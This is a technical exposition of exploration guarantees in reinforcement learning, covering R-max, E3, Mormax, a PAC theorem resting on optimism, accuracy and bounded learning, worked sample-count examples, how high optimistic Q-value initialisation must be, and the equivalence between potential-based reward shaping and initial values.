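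With R-max, the adversary cannot do this. The agent's plan guarantees a high return in the model against every adversary. If the adversary keeps the agent among known entries, where the model is accurate, the agent receives roughly that return. If the adversary lets the agent reach an unknown entry, the agent learns something. The proof needs almost no change, because the inequality holds for any fixed behaviour of the adversary.

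In a game, the agent has more to learn because each entry is a state together with a joint action. If each side has A actions, there are SA² entries, and the agent must observe the adversary's actions. It may never learn some entries, because the adversary can avoid an action forever. The guarantee requires only that the agent earn at least what an optimal policy would have guaranteed, not that it learn every entry.

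A repeated game has a single state and fixed payoffs, so there are no transition probabilities to estimate. One try is enough to learn everything about an entry, and the threshold m drops to 1.

### Sixty-four billion tries

When there are transitions to estimate, m is very large. In R-max as published, it is one more than the larger of two terms. One of these depends on δ and comes to a few thousand in a small problem. The other is

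(4STR_max/ε)³

With 10 states, T = 10, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 4,000³, or 6.4 × 10¹⁰, tries of each state-action pair. Two actions make 20 pairs, so the total is 1.3 × 10¹² tries. In the lemma's worst case with α = ε/2, each try takes an average of 20 attempts of ten steps, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ steps in all. At a thousand steps per second, this would take about 8,000 years. By comparison, on a ten-state version of the chain from the first section, an agent choosing actions at random reaches the far end in about a thousand steps on average.

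Very little of that number reflects the difficulty of learning. The published algorithm has a 4 inside the cube where a 2 is enough for the proof, which makes the number 8 times larger.

The cube comes from how Brafman and Tennenholtz apply the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. They allow an error of m^(−1/3), although sampling errors shrink faster, as m^(−1/2), so the probability of a misleading frequency is far smaller than it needs to be. Even without the factor of 8, it is below e⁻⁹⁹⁹, whereas about one in 600 for each pair would be enough when δ = 0.1. With a failure probability of that order, the same bound reduces m to about 60 million.

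Kakade reduced the number of samples needed further by loosening the definition of an accurate model. The simulation lemma above requires each of the S next-state probabilities to be accurate to within ε/(STR_max), but its proof uses only the sum of the errors, so the errors at each pair need only add up to at most ε/(TR_max). When some next states are likely and others rare, the rare ones have much smaller errors, so bounding the sum takes fewer samples than bounding each of the S errors separately. With the version of this bound that Strehl and colleagues use, m in the example falls to about 1.1 million.

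Ignoring logarithms, these changes reduce the dependence of m on the number of states from S³ to S² and then to S. With m proportional to S, trying each of the SA state-action pairs m times takes on the order of S²A tries in total, the same order as the number of transition probabilities in the MDP. Langford gives the same S²A scaling for E3.

Even this turns out to be more than an agent needs. Jamieson, in lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning, gives the simulation lemma for discounted rewards as an exact equation:

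Q^π − Q̂^π = γ(I − γP̂^π)⁻¹(P − P̂)V^π

P and P̂ are the true and estimated transition probabilities, and Q^π and Q̂^π are the values of a policy π under each. P̂^π is the estimated transition matrix when the agent follows π, and I is the identity matrix. The term (P − P̂)V^π is the model's error in predicting the value of the next state, and the inverse matrix adds up these errors over all later steps. Individual probabilities can therefore be wrong, as long as the predicted average value is right. Estimating the average of one fixed set of values takes a number of samples that doesn't depend on S.

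R-max can't use this directly, because the agent computes its values from the same samples and doesn't know beforehand which values it will need. *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2010) introduces a modified algorithm, Mormax, to get round this problem. R-max stops collecting data about a pair once it is known, but Mormax continues in fresh batches, whose size grows only with the logarithm of S. The agent considers re-estimating a known pair only if its value has fallen substantially since the last time. This can't happen very often, so the number of updates is limited, and the model needs to be accurate only for the values that come up. The number of exploratory steps then grows almost in proportion to S, not S².

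Whatever the value of m, the agent treats each pair as either known or unknown. With a threshold of 1.1 million, an agent that has tried a pair a million times still plans as though the pair led to the fictitious state. Rao and Whiteson, who propose an alternative called V-MAX, blame the poor practical performance of R-max and similar algorithms on this early phase, in which the agent explores randomly within each state until it has learned the model there with confidence.

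### What the agent must know in advance

To count visits, the agent has to recognise a state when it returns. Both algorithms assume it can, and Kearns and Singh concede that this may be impractical for some problems. If two states look the same to the agent, it pools their counts, and the resulting frequencies may describe neither state.

The thresholds also depend on S, R_max and T, so the agent needs to know these values or upper bounds on them. Neither algorithm has a proven way to work without this information about S or R_max, although Brafman and Tennenholtz believed that an agent could raise its estimate of R_max as it went along.

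T is the hardest of the three to know. With discounting, it follows from γ and the desired accuracy. For average reward, it is the return mixing time of the policy the agent competes with, which the agent could calculate only if it already knew the MDP. Both E3 and R-max avoid this problem by trying T = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with each phase long enough for the assumed T.

While the assumed T is too small, the agent may do badly. Once it reaches the true value, every phase is near-optimal, and these phases gradually outweigh the bad ones. If the true value is 10 and R_max is 1, about 100 further phases reduce the average loss from the early phases to 0.1 per step. The total number of steps needed is still polynomial in the true T.

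The agent can keep its counts from one phase to the next, but it never finishes exploring, because the threshold rises with the assumed T and known pairs become unknown again. Planning also gets slower. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that the assumed T will eventually be exponentially larger than the true one, and each plan will then take exponentially long to compute. They do not consider this serious, because it happens only after exponentially many steps, and an agent in an MDP can probably recognise well before then that its model is accurate enough.

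## The three conditions from which the guarantee follows

The guarantees for E3 and R-max both rest on the argument that an agent far from optimal is likely to learn something soon, and that there is a limit to how much it can learn. Strehl and colleagues generalised Kakade's version of this argument into a theorem about any agent that acts greedily on value estimates. The theorem holds however the agent computes the estimates, as long as they satisfy three conditions.

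### Optimism, accuracy and bounded learning

Let Q_t(s,a) be the agent's estimate just before its t-th action, V_t(s) the highest estimate in state s, and π_t the greedy policy at that moment. No estimate may exceed V_max.

Applying the theorem to an algorithm also requires choosing a set K of known pairs for each time step. For R-max, the natural choice is the pairs that the agent has tried m times, but the theorem allows K to depend on anything that has happened so far. K may change only when the agent changes one of its estimates (an update) or tries a pair outside K (an escape). The agent does not need access to K.

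The conditions refer to an MDP called M_K, in which known state-action pairs keep their true rewards and transition probabilities. An unknown pair leads to an extra state that the agent can't leave, where the rewards make the pair worth exactly Q_t(s,a), the agent's estimate. R-max uses a fictitious state in the same way, with every unknown pair worth V_max. M_K is used only in the proof. The agent couldn't build it because it doesn't know the true probabilities.

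Write V_K(s) for the value of the policy π_t in M_K. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following must hold in every state and at every step:

- Optimism: V_t(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε
- Accuracy: V_t(s) ≤ V_K(s) + ε
- Bounded learning: over the whole run, the updates and escapes number at most ζ

Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the agent's policy is within 4ε of optimal on all but about

V_max · ζ / (ε(1 − γ))

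steps, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factors ln(1/δ) and ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))).

The optimism condition applies only to the highest action-value estimate in each state, so the agent may underestimate the other actions. An earlier version of the theorem, from a 2006 conference paper now online as *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2012), required optimism about every state-action pair.

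The accuracy condition is weaker than it sounds. M_K uses the agent's own estimates for unknown pairs, so those estimates count as accurate even if they are badly wrong. The condition rules out only a high estimate that the agent could keep acting on while it stays among known pairs and never receives what it expects.

The choice of K therefore involves a trade-off between accuracy and escapes. If K is empty, accuracy holds automatically, but every step is an escape. Including every pair in K rules out escapes, but then V_t must be within ε of the true value of the agent's policy. A proof for a particular algorithm needs a K that keeps both the errors and the number of escapes small.

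### From the conditions to a count of bad steps

The proof uses a horizon of H steps from the agent's current state s_t, where H = (1/(1 − γ)) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))). Discounted rewards beyond this horizon total at most ε. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, H is about 46. Let W be the event that the agent makes an update or an escape within those H steps.

Until W happens, the agent's estimates and K stay the same. The agent follows π_t through known pairs, where M_K and the real MDP are identical. Its real prospects can therefore differ from those in M_K only on runs in which W happens. The difference on such a run is at most 2V_max, because a policy in M_K might collect up to V_max from known pairs and then up to V_max more from the estimate for an unknown one. If V_K(s_t, H) counts only the first H rewards, this gives

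V^{A_t}(s_t) ≥ V_K(s_t, H) − 2V_max · Pr(W)

The left-hand side is the value of the learning algorithm itself, as in Kakade's definition of sample complexity. It includes rewards after step H, which cannot lower the value because rewards are never negative.

Three replacements, each costing at most ε, lead from V_K(s_t, H) to the optimal value:

V_K(s_t, H) ≥ V_K(s_t) − ε, by the choice of H

V_K(s_t) ≥ V_t(s_t) − ε, by accuracy

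V_t(s_t) ≥ V*(s_t) − ε, by optimism

Together, these give

V^{A_t}(s_t) ≥ V*(s_t) − 3ε − 2V_max · Pr(W)

If Pr(W) is below ε/(2V_max), the last term is less than ε and the agent is within 4ε of optimal. So a step can be bad only if the agent has at least an ε/(2V_max) probability of making an update or an escape within H steps.

We can count the bad steps by grouping them into windows of H steps. The first window starts at the first bad step, and each later window starts at the first bad step after the previous window ends. Each window contains an update or an escape with probability at least ε/(2V_max), and the whole run contains at most ζ of these events. The expected number of windows is therefore at most ζ · 2V_max/ε, and each window contains at most H bad steps. The factor ln(1/δ) turns this bound on the average into one that holds with high probability.

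The windows aren't independent, because what the agent learns in one affects what it does in the next. Strehl and Littman deal with this by conditioning on the agent's history. The minimum probability holds whatever happened before the window began, which is enough for the bound.

With V_max = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the minimum probability is 0.005. Each update or escape then allows for an average of 200 windows of 46 steps, or about 9,200 bad steps. An agent that must be within 0.1 of optimal, rather than 0.4, needs ε = 0.025, which makes this number larger.

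The theorem requires optimism and accuracy in all states, but this argument uses them only in the agent's current state. The estimates never have to approach Q*, so an agent can satisfy all three conditions and remain badly wrong about parts of the environment it has no reason to visit.

### Dropping one condition at a time

For each condition, there is an agent that satisfies the other two and acts badly forever.

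In the chain from the first section, with 20 forward moves, a reward of 1 at the end and γ = 0.99, the optimal value at the start is at least 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the agent breaks ties in favour of the reset. It then resets at every step and receives no reward, so its estimates stay at zero. If K contains every pair, accuracy holds exactly, because the agent's estimates and its actual return are both zero. There are no updates or escapes, so ζ is zero. Yet every step is bad for any ε below 0.2, because optimism fails.

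If the same agent had broken ties in favour of moving forward, it would have reached the reward on its first attempt. The conditions guarantee good behaviour, but they are not necessary for it.

Suppose an agent never lowers its estimates. One state offers two actions, left with a reward of 0.1 and right with a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. Both estimates stay at V_max = 10, and the agent breaks ties in favour of left, so it always chooses left. Optimism holds throughout, but the agent gets a value of 1 when it could get 10. If K contains left, accuracy fails, because the agent's estimate for a known action is 10 and the true value is 1. If K doesn't contain left, accuracy holds but every step is an escape. No choice of K satisfies both conditions, so optimism is useful only if the agent lowers its estimates when outcomes are worse than estimated.

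Bounded learning can fail even when optimism and accuracy hold. An example is an endless row of rooms, each with two doors. One door, chosen at random for each room, gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. Both lead to the next room, and there is no way back. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value in every room is 10. An agent that starts all its estimates at 10 has exactly the right V_t, so optimism holds. If K contains the pairs it has already tried, accuracy also holds without error, because every door it meets is unknown. But the agent can only guess, so its expected return from every room is 5 instead of 10, and every step is both an escape from K and a mistake.

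If the row looped back to the start after a million rooms, the agent could learn the doors. One try would reveal everything about a door, so ζ would be about two million. The guarantee would hold, but only after a very long period of guessing. An agent could do better only if the rooms shared a feature, such as a mark on the better door, that let it apply what it learned in one room to the next.

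### R-max and its bound

In the discounted version of R-max that Strehl and colleagues analyse, the value estimate for each state-action pair stays at V_max until the pair has been tried m times, and K is the set of pairs tried at least m times.

Bounded learning is the easiest condition to check. At most SAm escapes can occur, by the same pigeonhole count as before. The estimates change only when a state-action pair is tried for the m-th time, and that step is already counted as an escape, so ζ is at most SAm.

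The other two conditions follow from the simulation lemma. The agent's model and M_K differ only on known pairs, where the agent's model uses observed frequencies. If m is large enough, every policy has nearly the same value in both. The agent's estimates are the values of its policy in its model, up to a small planning error, so they are close to V_K, as the accuracy condition requires.

Optimism holds for the same reason as in the previous section. Unknown state-action pairs have value V_max in M_K, so the optimal policy there has value at least V*. The agent's estimates can fall below that optimal value only through errors in its model and its planning, and Strehl and colleagues allow ε/2 for each.

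The remaining question is how large m must be. By the simulation lemma for discounted rewards, the reward error at each known pair, and the sum of the errors in its next-state probabilities, must be at most of order

η = ε(1 − γ)/V_max

The sum of the errors is twice the largest amount by which the observed frequency of any *set* of next states exceeds its true probability. For one set, the probability that this excess is more than η/2 is at most e^(−mη²/2). S next states form 2^S sets, so the probability that at least one set has an excess this large is at most 2^S · e^(−mη²/2). To keep this small, m must be of order S/η².

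This is where the second factor of S comes from: the number of tries per pair grows with S, as does the number of pairs. The rest is substitution. With V_max = 1/(1 − γ), the bound on the number of bad steps becomes

S²A · V_max³/(ε³(1 − γ)³) = S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

For a small problem with S = 10, A = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the quantities are as follows, omitting constant and logarithmic factors.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
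|---|---|---|
| Permitted model error η | ε(1 − γ)/V_max | 0.001 |
| Tries per pair m | S/η² | 10⁷ |
| Escapes ζ | SAm | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Bad steps | V_max · ζ/(ε(1 − γ)) | 2 × 10¹¹ |

For an environment with only twenty state–action pairs, 2 × 10¹¹ steps would take more than six years at a thousand steps per second. In the formula, m contributes two of the three factors of 1/ε and four of the six factors of 1/(1 − γ). The other factors come from counting windows, which depends on how unlikely an escape can be and how far ahead the agent has to look.

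Kakade also arrived at the second factor of S another way. To find a good plan for one set of known states fixed in advance, the agent needs a number of tries per pair that grows only with the logarithm of S. R-max plans with at most S such sets during a run, and if these were also fixed in advance, covering all of them would add only another logarithm. But the agent's own data determine which states become known and in what order. Kakade therefore considered a guarantee for all 2^S possible sets, and the logarithm of 2^S again gives a factor of S.

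Szita and Szepesvári later removed this factor with Mormax, and *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) then gave upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors.

### What the theorem does not assume

The bound for R-max includes S and A, but the theorem represents the amount to learn only through ζ. The agent also doesn't need a table with one entry per state-action pair. Strehl and colleagues note that a function approximator could hold the estimates implicitly, and that similar proofs cover some environments with continuous states, such as those with linear dynamics. Each such proof still has to show that ζ is finite, because it may not be, as in the endless row of rooms.

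They also say that acting greedily is not really a restriction, because any algorithm counts as greedy if you give the action it chooses a value of 1 and all others a value of 0. This is formally correct but doesn't make the theorem apply to every algorithm. With those values, V_t is 1 everywhere, so optimism fails in any state where V* is more than 1 + ε.

The agent doesn't have to solve its model completely, either. *Incremental Model-based Learners* introduces RTDP-RMAX, which keeps R-max's model but recalculates only one estimate per step, for the pair it has just tried. In the version that Strehl and colleagues analyse, the agent updates an estimate only if doing so lowers it by at least a fixed amount. Since no estimate starts above V_max or falls below zero, this limits the number of updates. K contains the pairs that have m tries and whose estimates are nearly consistent with the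 model, so acting on an outdated estimate counts as an escape from K. The resulting bound has the same form as R-max's.

In a test on an environment with seven states and six actions, R-max took 11,286 steps to collect a total reward of 15,000 and recalculated 336,384 estimates, while RTDP-RMAX took 11,127 steps and recalculated 4,438. An agent choosing actions at random took 90,252 steps. The difference in steps between R-max and RTDP-RMAX was not significant, but RTDP-RMAX needed much less computation. The experiment does little to test the theorem, however, because the best values of m were 9 for R-max and 1 for RTDP-RMAX, and the proof does not support values that low in a noisy environment.

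The theorem also doesn't require independent samples, although the usual bounds on sampling error do. Strehl and Littman show what can go wrong in an example with three states and one action. State 1 always leads to state 2. State 2 leads back to state 1 or on to state 3 with equal probability, and the agent can't leave state 3. If the agent estimates the probability of moving from state 2 to state 1 using ten visits to state 2, it must have returned to state 1 after each of the first nine. Its estimate is therefore 0.9 or 1, although the true probability is 0.5.

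The proof still holds because the agent rarely makes ten visits. It does so with probability 1 in 512, or about 0.2 per cent. Ten independent samples would give an estimate of at least 0.9 with probability 1.1 per cent, so the agent is less likely to be misled than it would be if its samples were independent. Strehl and Littman prove that, in general, the probability that the agent observes any particular sequence of m outcomes is at most the probability of drawing that sequence independently. Bounds for martingales, sequences in which each new error averages zero given everything before it, lead to the same conclusion.

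Szita and Szepesvári found a related gap in some earlier proofs, which assumed that the agent would eventually collect all m samples. The agent may not, because it can decide that a state isn't worth visiting and never return. They closed the gap by using the true probabilities in place of the missing samples. The agent doesn't know these probabilities, but they are used only in the proof.

Finally, the theorem doesn't specify where optimism comes from. Most proofs of optimism work by induction. Suppose every estimate is currently at least as high as Q*. If the agent could update a pair exactly, it would set

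Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · Σ T(s,a,s′) · V_t(s′)

Every V_t(s′) on the right-hand side is at least V*(s′), so the new estimate is at least Q*(s,a). Exact updates therefore preserve optimism, whatever order the agent makes them in. Updates from samples may not, because an unlucky sample can make the right-hand side too low.

High initial values establish only the base case of this induction. Each algorithm needs something else to keep its estimates optimistic once they depend on noisy samples. R-max waits until it has m samples, so that any shortfall is small. Strehl and Littman's model-based interval estimation (MBIE) uses data from the first sample onward but adds a margin for sampling error, and it achieves the same bound, S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), up to logarithmic factors. Delayed Q-learning, which keeps no lasting model, waits for a batch of samples and also adds a small margin.

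The starting case requires only that each initial estimate be at least Q*(s,a). Setting every estimate to V_max is the simplest way to ensure this without knowing anything about the environment, but it also makes the agent investigate state-action pairs that it could have ignored with lower estimates that still met the requirement.

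## How high the initial values must be

R-max and Delayed Q-learning can start from any values at or above Q*, because they collect a batch of samples before changing an estimate. Plain Q-learning changes an estimate after every sample. If the agent also acts greedily, its only protection against an unlucky run of samples is high initial values. These must exceed Q* by enough to keep an action's estimate high while the agent gathers data about it.

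Deterministic environments don't need this extra height, because without noise no update can push an optimistic estimate below Q*. Lim and DeJong (2005), in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, credit Koenig and Simmons with a proof that optimistic Q-learning finds an optimal policy in polynomial time in such environments. When outcomes are noisy, starting at V_max can fail more than half the time.

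### A good action lost to bad luck

Consider one state with two actions and γ = 0. Action A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Action B always pays 0.5. Both estimates start at Q₀, and the learning rate for an action's n-th trial is 1/(n + 1). An action's estimate after n trials is then a plain average in which the initial value counts as one extra reward:

Q = (Q₀ + sum of rewards)/(n + 1)

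If Q₀ is above 0.5, B's estimate falls towards 0.5 but never reaches it. The greedy agent therefore abandons A for ever if and only if A's estimate drops to 0.5 or below at some point. After such a drop, A's estimate stays below B's. While A's estimate is above 0.5, further trials of B eventually bring B's estimate below it, and the agent returns to A.

A's estimate is at or below 0.5 when its number of successes minus failures is at most 1 − 2Q₀. For Q₀ = 1, this means A has had at least one more failure than successes.

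The chance of this follows from the gambler's-ruin argument. Let p be the probability that the score ever falls one point below its present level. With probability 0.4 it does so on the next trial. With probability 0.6 it rises instead and then has to fall two points, which has probability p². Hence

p = 0.4 + 0.6p²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and 2/3 is the right one because the score tends to rise. The agent abandons the better action in two runs out of three, even though an initial value of 1 equals V_max and is well above A's true value of 0.6.

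For Q₀ = 10, the score has to fall 19 points, which has probability (2/3)¹⁹, or about 0.0005. But the agent then spends more time on B. After m trials, B's estimate is 0.5 + 9.5/(m + 1), so the agent needs 94 trials to bring it down to 0.6, and a few more whenever A's estimate dips below its true value. Each trial of B loses 0.1 in expected reward, so the 94 trials lose 9.4 in total.

| Initial value Q₀ | Probability of abandoning A | Trials of B if the agent keeps A (at least) |
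|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 44 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 94 |

The risk falls exponentially as Q₀ rises, while the drawback of a higher Q₀ grows only in proportion to it. In this example, it is therefore better to set Q₀ far above any value the agent could obtain.

### The start that greedy Q-learning needs

Even-Dar and Mansour (2001), in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning*, worked out a sufficient height for any MDP in which the agent can get from every state to every other. Let α_i be the learning rate at a pair's i-th update, and let

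β_T = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_T)

This is the weight that the initial value still has after T updates. Even-Dar and Mansour set every initial value to

Q₀ = V_max/β_T

Rewards are never negative in this setting, so even if every sample is zero, an action's estimate stays at or above V_max throughout its first T updates. T is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sampling error stays within (1 − γ)ε at every later time. Errors of at most ε in the estimates for the next states also carry over, but discounting reduces them to γε. Since (1 − γ)ε + γε = ε, the highest estimate in each state never falls more than ε below V*.

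Any action the agent takes infinitely often is therefore within ε of optimal. The estimates for such actions converge to their true values, and the agent would eventually choose another action over one whose true value was further below optimal. The theorem guarantees that for any Δ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy eventually stays within (ε + Δ)/(1 − γ) of optimal. If ε is smaller than the smallest gap between an optimal action and a worse one, the agent converges to an optimal policy.

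With learning rates of 1/(i + 1), β_T is 1/(T + 1), so the initial value has to be (T + 1)·V_max. In the two-action example, a standard bound on sampling error gives a T of about 580 for a failure probability of 0.0005, so the initial value must also be about 580. An initial value of 10 gives the same protection. The theorem requires a much higher value because it keeps the estimate at V_max even through 580 failures in a row, which practically never happen.

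With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, V_max = 100 and a final policy within 1 of optimal, T is of order 10¹², ignoring constants and logarithms. The initial values would then have to be around 10¹⁴.

The formula also requires a first learning rate below 1. If α₁ = 1, the first update erases the initial value, β_T is zero, and no finite initial value is high enough. Even-Dar and Mansour's analysis uses a rate of 1/n^ω on the n-th trial, which is 1 on the first trial, so their theorem needs a small change, such as starting n at two. With rates of 1/n in the two-action example, the agent abandons A with probability at least 2/3 however high Q₀ is.

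The general framework in *Generalized Optimistic Q-Learning with Provable Efficiency* (Neustroev and de Weerdt, 2020) requires a first learning rate of α₁ = 1, because all the provably efficient Q-learning algorithms it unifies use that rate. In those algorithms, high initial values only make the agent try each state-action pair once, and bonuses added at later updates keep the estimates optimistic.

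### How long the start lasts

Even-Dar and Mansour prove that a time exists after which the agent behaves well, but they give no bound on it. Neustroev and de Weerdt's table of Q-learning variants still has a question mark for the regret of Even-Dar and Mansour's algorithm.

An example with a single state shows how late that time can be. Suppose the state has one action, which gives no reward and leads back to the same state, so its true value is zero. Each update multiplies the estimate by 1 − α(1 − γ), because the sample includes the inflated estimate. With γ = 0.99 and learning rates of 1/(n + 1), the agent needs about 2 × 10³⁰ trials to halve the estimate and about 10¹⁴⁰⁰ to reduce it from 10¹⁴ to 1. Even-Dar and Mansour later showed, in work that Lim and DeJong cite, that convergence time with learning rates of 1/n grows exponentially with the effective horizon.

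Rates that fall more slowly shorten this time but require a higher initial value. With rates of 1/√(n + 1), the estimate halves after about 1,300 trials. But the initial value loses its influence while the agent still depends on it, so for T = 100 that value must be about 850 million times V_max, compared with 101 times for rates of 1/(n + 1).

Lim and DeJong studied a constant rate. They proved that if all values start at or above Q* and

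α ≤ 2ε²(1 − γ)²/(V_max² · ln(2/δ))

then after each update, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is at least Q* − ε. The start needs no extra height because the small steps average out the noise. For γ = 0.9, V_max = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the largest permitted rate is about 0.00004.

The probability δ applies to each update separately, so the risk grows over the run. Lim and DeJong point out that δ can be made much smaller without reducing α nearly as much, because α depends only on the logarithm of δ. Dividing δ by a million in this example makes α about 3.6 times smaller. But no choice of δ gives a guarantee for an endless run, because with a constant learning rate recent samples always carry the same weight, and a long enough streak of failures can bring down the estimate of any action that sometimes gives no reward. In the two-action example, an agent with a constant rate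 is certain to abandon A eventually, whatever its initial values. At α = 0.05, A's estimate typically strays by 0.08 from its mean of 0.6, and the agent usually abandons A within a few hundred trials.

Lim and DeJong's experiments used α = 0.05, far above what their proposition permits, and optimism still helped a great deal. In one task, a line of states had a reward of 10 at one end and an easier-to-reach reward of 1 at the other. Agents with low initial values and 10 per cent random actions soon settled on the smaller reward, and did worse than an agent that acted entirely at random. The time an optimistic agent needed grew far more slowly with the length of the line. In another task with only one goal, low but non-zero random initial values worked better than optimistic ones, because the optimistic agent spent time lowering its estimates. Lim and DeJong believed that a polynomial bound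 for this kind of Q-learning could be proved, but they could not show that the initial errors vanish fast enough.

Even-Dar and Mansour's second algorithm, incremental Q-learning, keeps the agent from permanently abandoning any action. It adds a promotion term to each action's estimate. The term grows whenever the agent takes a different action in that state and returns to zero when the agent takes that action. The agent therefore retries every action infinitely often, and its policy converges to an optimal one without high initial values. But it keeps taking poor actions forever, though more and more rarely. If any of them is more than ε worse than the best action, the agent's sample complexity is infinite.

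### Lower starts that are still safe

When an algorithm has another way to handle noise, the initial values only have to be at least Q*. Strehl and colleagues call a function U(s,a) with this property an admissible heuristic, by analogy with search heuristics that never overestimate the remaining distance to a goal. In a maze with a single reward of 1 at the exit, for example, ignoring the walls gives a minimum number of moves n to the exit, so γⁿ⁻¹ is never lower than the true value.

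Strehl and colleagues proved bounds on the number of bad steps that improve as U gets closer to V*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for R-max is

V_max³ · S · N_U / (ε³(1 − γ)³)

where N_U is the number of pairs with U(s,a) ≥ V*(s) − ε. For Delayed Q-learning it is

V_max³ · Σ max(0, U(s,a) − V*(s)) / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁴)

where the sum is over all pairs. In both formulas, V_max only has to be an upper bound on U.

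The R-max bound counts only the state-action pairs whose initial value is at least V*(s) − ε. With high probability, the agent never tries a pair with a lower initial value, because the estimate for some other action in that state stays higher. Each counted pair adds the same amount to the bound, since R-max has to try it m times before it can lower the estimate.

Delayed Q-learning lowers an estimate in steps of at least a fixed size. Once the estimate for a state-action pair falls below V*(s), the agent stops choosing that action, so the number of reductions is at most the distance from the initial value U(s,a) to V*(s) divided by the step size. A pair that starts just above V*(s) needs very few reductions.

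Suppose a state has four actions, its optimal value is 10, and ε = 1.

| Action | True value Q* | Start at V_max | Informed start U |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 100 | 11 |
| b | 9 | 100 | 10.5 |
| c | 5 | 100 | 8 |
| d | 2 | 100 | 6 |

With the informed start, this state contributes two pairs to N_U instead of four, which halves its share of the R-max bound. Its contribution to the sum for Delayed Q-learning falls from 360 to 1.5. The informed values for c and d are still too high by 3 and 4, but they add nothing to either bound because they are below 10.

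Knowing that the largest possible value is below the default V_max helps even when U is the same for every pair. In the maze with a single reward of 1, no value exceeds 1, but the default V_max for γ = 0.99 is 100. For the same ε, using 1 instead of 100 divides the R-max bound by a million and the Delayed Q-learning bound by a hundred million.

An initial value that is too low does much more harm than one that is too high. If action a started at 8.5, the agent could settle on b, whose estimate would not fall below 9, and never try a, losing 1 for ever. An extra 1 on a's initial value would only add some trials.

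### Shaping rewards and shifting them

Designers often give an agent extra rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Badly chosen extra rewards can change which policy is best, for instance if the agent can collect them repeatedly by going in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s) for each state and adds

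F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an endless run that starts in s₀, these extra rewards have a discounted total of −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that extra rewards of any other form can make a suboptimal policy look best, unless one assumes more about the MDP.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found that Q-learning doesn't need the extra rewards at all. Take one agent that starts at Q₀ and receives them, and another that starts at Q₀ + Φ and doesn't. Given the same experience, both compute the same correction at every update:

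r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) = r + γ · max [Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]

The two agents' value estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Greedy, ε-greedy and Boltzmann agents choose actions by the differences between their estimated values, so the two agents behave identically. Wiewiora concluded that a designer with a table of values should simply add the potential to the initial values. He also warned that a potential can be harmful. One that makes the initial values pessimistic can bring back the exponential search times of the chain.

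The equivalence also means that a good potential doesn't guarantee faster learning. If an agent already starts at V_max, adding Φ = V* is the same as starting it at V_max + V*, and these higher values take longer to come down. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests the true V* as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. The shaped value of every optimal action is then zero, and that of every other action is negative. Learning is fastest from slightly pessimistic initial values, just below zero, because the first optimal action the agent finds in a state immediately looks better than the rest. With a rougher potential, the same initial values could leave the best action untried. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) also relates the speed of ε-greedy learning to how optimistic the initial values are relative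 to the potential.

If Φ is a constant c, the extra reward is −(1 − γ)c at every step. Raising all initial values by c therefore has the same effect as subtracting (1 − γ)c from every reward. With γ = 0.99, initial values of 100 with rewards between 0 and 1 are equivalent to initial values of zero with rewards between −1 and 0.

So whether initial values of zero are optimistic depends on the rewards. In the first section's example, the reward was 0.1 for going left and 1 for going right, and an agent that started with estimates of zero could go left for ever. If both rewards are reduced by 1, left gives −0.9 and right gives 0. The same agent now goes left at most once, because its estimate for left then drops below zero while its estimate for right is still zero. Designers of mazes often give the agent a negative reward for each step, which makes initial values of zero optimistic whether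 or not they intended it.

Shifting every reward by the same constant is sure to preserve the optimal policy only if the task never ends or always lasts the same number of steps. If the agent can end an episode early, subtracting 1 from every reward favours shorter episodes and can change the optimal policy. The value of a finished episode stays at zero, so the shift is no longer equivalent to shaping with a constant potential.

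### When nobody knows the largest reward

If the designer knows the lowest and highest possible rewards, they can shift and rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and 1/(1 − γ) is then an admissible initial value. Without an upper bound on rewards, no finite initial value is certain to be admissible.

Guessing V_max too high preserves the guarantee but requires more exploration. The R-max bound grows with the cube of V_max, so a guess ten times too high makes the bound a thousand times larger. It also increases the number of trials per state-action pair a hundredfold.

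An agent that starts with a low guess of the maximum reward, and raises it whenever it sees a larger one, may never go where the larger rewards are. Suppose γ = 0.9, the agent can earn 1 per step where it is, and it always assumes that rewards can be up to twice the largest it has seen. It then values an untried action at 20 and staying put at 10. If the untried action is seven unrewarded steps away, going there is worth 0.9⁷ · 20, or about 9.6, so the agent stays where it is, even if the action would give a reward of 1,000.

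### Putting the optimism in the model

High initial Q-values do little for an agent that plans with a model, because each round of value iteration shrinks their influence by a factor of γ. With γ = 0.99, an initial value of 100 contributes about 0.004 after a thousand rounds, even if the agent has taken no new steps. Szita and Lőrincz point out that more planning spreads real rewards through the Q-table faster but also erases the optimism faster.

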